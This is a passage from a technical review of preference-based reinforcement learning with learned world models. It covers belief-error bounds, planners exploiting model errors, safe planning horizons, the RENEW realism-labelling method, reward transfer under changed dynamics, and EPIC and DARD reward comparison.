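Zolnouri and Cayci tested each link of this chain separately. In environments with 20 states, they ran one filter with the true model and another with a slightly wrong one. The gap between the two beliefs widened and then levelled off. It was roughly proportional to the model's error and was larger when $\alpha$ was larger, as the theory predicts.

Learning the model itself took 21 million steps of data per trial for environments with 25 states (105,000 recorded trajectories of 200 steps each). After 20 rounds of fitting, the median error in the model's parameters was still 42% of its starting value. The researchers had also selected environments that satisfied their conditions.

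The reward experiment added belief errors of a chosen size to artificial data, without running a filter or learning dynamics, then fitted a reward to between 10 and 50,000 simulated labels. The measured error fell with more labels and was generally larger when beliefs were worse. However, the error measure itself changes with the belief error, so the same mistake in the reward weights can count up to 2.7 times as much at the largest belief error as at the smallest. When error is measured in ordinary distance instead, the curves for different belief errors sometimes cross, so the evidence for a lasting effect of belief error is weaker than it appears in the main plot.

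The guarantee is also very loose. At the smallest belief error tested, the part of the bound that labels cannot reduce is about 8, while the largest possible error in that experiment is about 4. The theory identifies which errors more labels will not fix, but does not usefully estimate their size. It also does not apply directly to REED, which learns its own features and computes no beliefs.

### Plans that exploit the model

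Planning adds the risk of model exploitation, where the planner chooses actions whose predicted results are too good because of errors in the learned dynamics model. For example, if the model wrongly predicts a gap in a maze wall, the planner is likely to send the agent through it when that shortens the route. REED avoids this problem because it doesn't use its predictor to choose actions, but methods such as MoP-RL and UBP2 are exposed to it.

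*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many states, this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, even among nearly optimal policies. The result excludes models that rank all policies correctly or all equally. It also proves that whenever wrong dynamics reverse the order of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse it under the true dynamics. A wrong ranking alone therefore does not show whether to correct the reward or the dynamics.

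Small reversals may do no harm, so the paper also asks how far ahead an agent can safely plan if it tolerates reversals of up to $\varepsilon$ in return. With rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of next states, over all states and actions. The horizon is the effective one, $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 and $\delta$ is 1%, the safe horizon is about 25 steps. The common choice $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of 100, for which $\delta$ would have to be about 0.05%.

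Because $\delta$ is a worst-case error, one badly modelled transition can greatly shorten the guaranteed safe horizon. If the model assigns probability 1 to the robot passing through a wall at one spot, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to $1+\varepsilon$, or six steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The formula is tight in the worst case, but the safe horizon for a particular task may be much longer, for example if no useful route passes that spot.

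### Asking which clip looks real

Labels about the task can reinforce a shortcut through a wall, so *RENEW* trains the dynamics model on labels about realism instead. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the log-probability of a segment under the dynamics model replaces its summed reward:

$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_t \log \hat f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose the robot walks into a wall, and the model assigns a 60% chance to it passing through and a 30% chance to it staying put. The predicted probability that the teacher finds staying put more realistic is $0.3/(0.3+0.6) = 33\%$. If the teacher chooses staying put, training raises the model's probability for that outcome and lowers it for passing through.

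RENEW repeats four steps:

1. Measure how much several dynamics models disagree about each state.
2. Pick starting states, favouring those with more disagreement.
3. Simulate several possible next states from each, and have the teacher pick the most realistic one.
4. Train the models on the answers.

The experiments used single transitions because longer clips accumulate errors and become hard to judge. A program supplied the answers by measuring which candidate was closer to the true next state.

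In small puzzle environments, a model learning dynamics this way from scratch generally needed about a million labels on randomly chosen transitions to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. At three to five seconds each, a million labels take 830 to 1,390 hours. A recorded transition shows the whole next state, but a label shows only which of two guesses at it is better. If both guesses are wrong, the label raises the probability of a wrong transition.

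Correcting a model that is mostly right takes far fewer labels. The table shows the percentage of maze transitions predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 labels, which a person could give in about 80 to 130 minutes.

| Maze | Before | Random starting states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
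| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW's lead over random selection is clear in the smaller mazes but could be due to chance in the two larger ones. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 labels on randomly chosen states made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced the model's error by about a third. The paper suggests that random selection overwrites predictions that were already correct. On two simple tasks with continuous states, random selection did better than RENEW when the teacher compared two candidates at a time.

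These tests measured prediction errors and disagreement between models, but not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. A 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of square and move, so an accuracy of 97.2% can leave about 11 wrong, and a planner may need only one of them to exploit the model. RENEW can also miss an error that all its models share. If no recording shows a robot hitting a certain wall, the models may all predict that the robot passes through it, and their agreement makes a question about that wall less likely.

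Penalising plans on which the models disagree, as Sim-OPRL does, requires no extra labels. But it too misses errors that the models share, and it may steer the agent away from good behaviour that the data do not cover.

### When the dynamics change

Even an accurate dynamics model becomes wrong when the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns that a firm push moves a cup to the edge of a shelf, where the user wants it. REED's representation of the state and action contains information about where the cup will end up, and the reward model learns to give the push a high reward. If someone then polishes the shelf, the same push sends the cup over the edge. The reward model still gives the push the same high reward because its inputs, the state and action, are the same.

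Any reward model that takes a state and an action as input, including PEBBLE's, can make this mistake, though the risk may be greater for REED. If the reward model recognises a fallen cup, it gives low rewards to the steps after the push, which limits the damage unless the task ends with the push.

Training the encoder on new transitions may not fix the reward. The old labels still rank segments with the firm push higher, but the updated representation associates that push with a falling cup. Refitting the reward to those labels could therefore teach the agent to knock cups off the shelf. A reward that takes the actual next state as input would distinguish the two outcomes, but the old labels may not cover the falling cup.

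In the experiments on REED and Hindsight PRIOR, the robot's body and the friction stayed the same after the reward was learned, so how well a dynamics-aware reward transfers to changed dynamics is still an open question. A direct test would freeze the rewards from REED and PEBBLE, use them to train new policies under different friction, and measure the policies' true returns.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

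Comparing reward functions directly is a check that takes less computation. One measure, EPIC, removes the effect of potential-based shaping and then computes how closely two reward functions correlate. The first step evaluates rewards on transitions between arbitrary pairs of states, including physically impossible ones, such as a robot crossing a room in a single time step. This is appropriate when the comparison should hold under any dynamics, but a learned reward is unreliable on transitions unlike those in its training data.

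Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, which uses a model of the dynamics to choose more realistic transitions. It transforms each reward function $R$ into

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $A$ is a random action, and the dynamics model predicts $S'$ from $s$ and $S''$ from $s'$. The extra terms cancel any shaping. The distance between two transformed rewards with correlation $\rho$ is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated.

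Wulfe and colleagues measured how far several reward functions were from the true one, then trained a policy on each. The table shows distances computed on transitions from random actions.

| Task and reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, fitted to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, fitted to preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |
| Bouncing Balls, fitted to reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
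| Bouncing Balls, fitted to preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |

On Reacher, EPIC ranks the preference-based reward as better, although the policy trained on it achieved a far lower return. DARD ranks the rewards correctly on both tasks. The size of its distances is harder to interpret, because an increase of 0.014 corresponds to a large loss of return on Reacher, while an increase of 0.082 corresponds to a small loss on Bouncing Balls.

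DARD assumes that the dynamics stay similar, so a low DARD distance does not show that a reward will still work under new dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that was correct on possible transitions and random on impossible ones. Its DARD distance from the true reward was 0, and policies trained on it did well. If the dynamics changed so that some of the impossible transitions became possible, the agent would receive random rewards for them.

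Computing DARD with a model of the new dynamics might reveal such problems before anyone trains a policy. It would still need a trusted reference reward, which is available in a simulator but not when a human provides the preferences. DARD also becomes sensitive to noise when nearby transitions have almost the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues warn that this happens in robot tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards.
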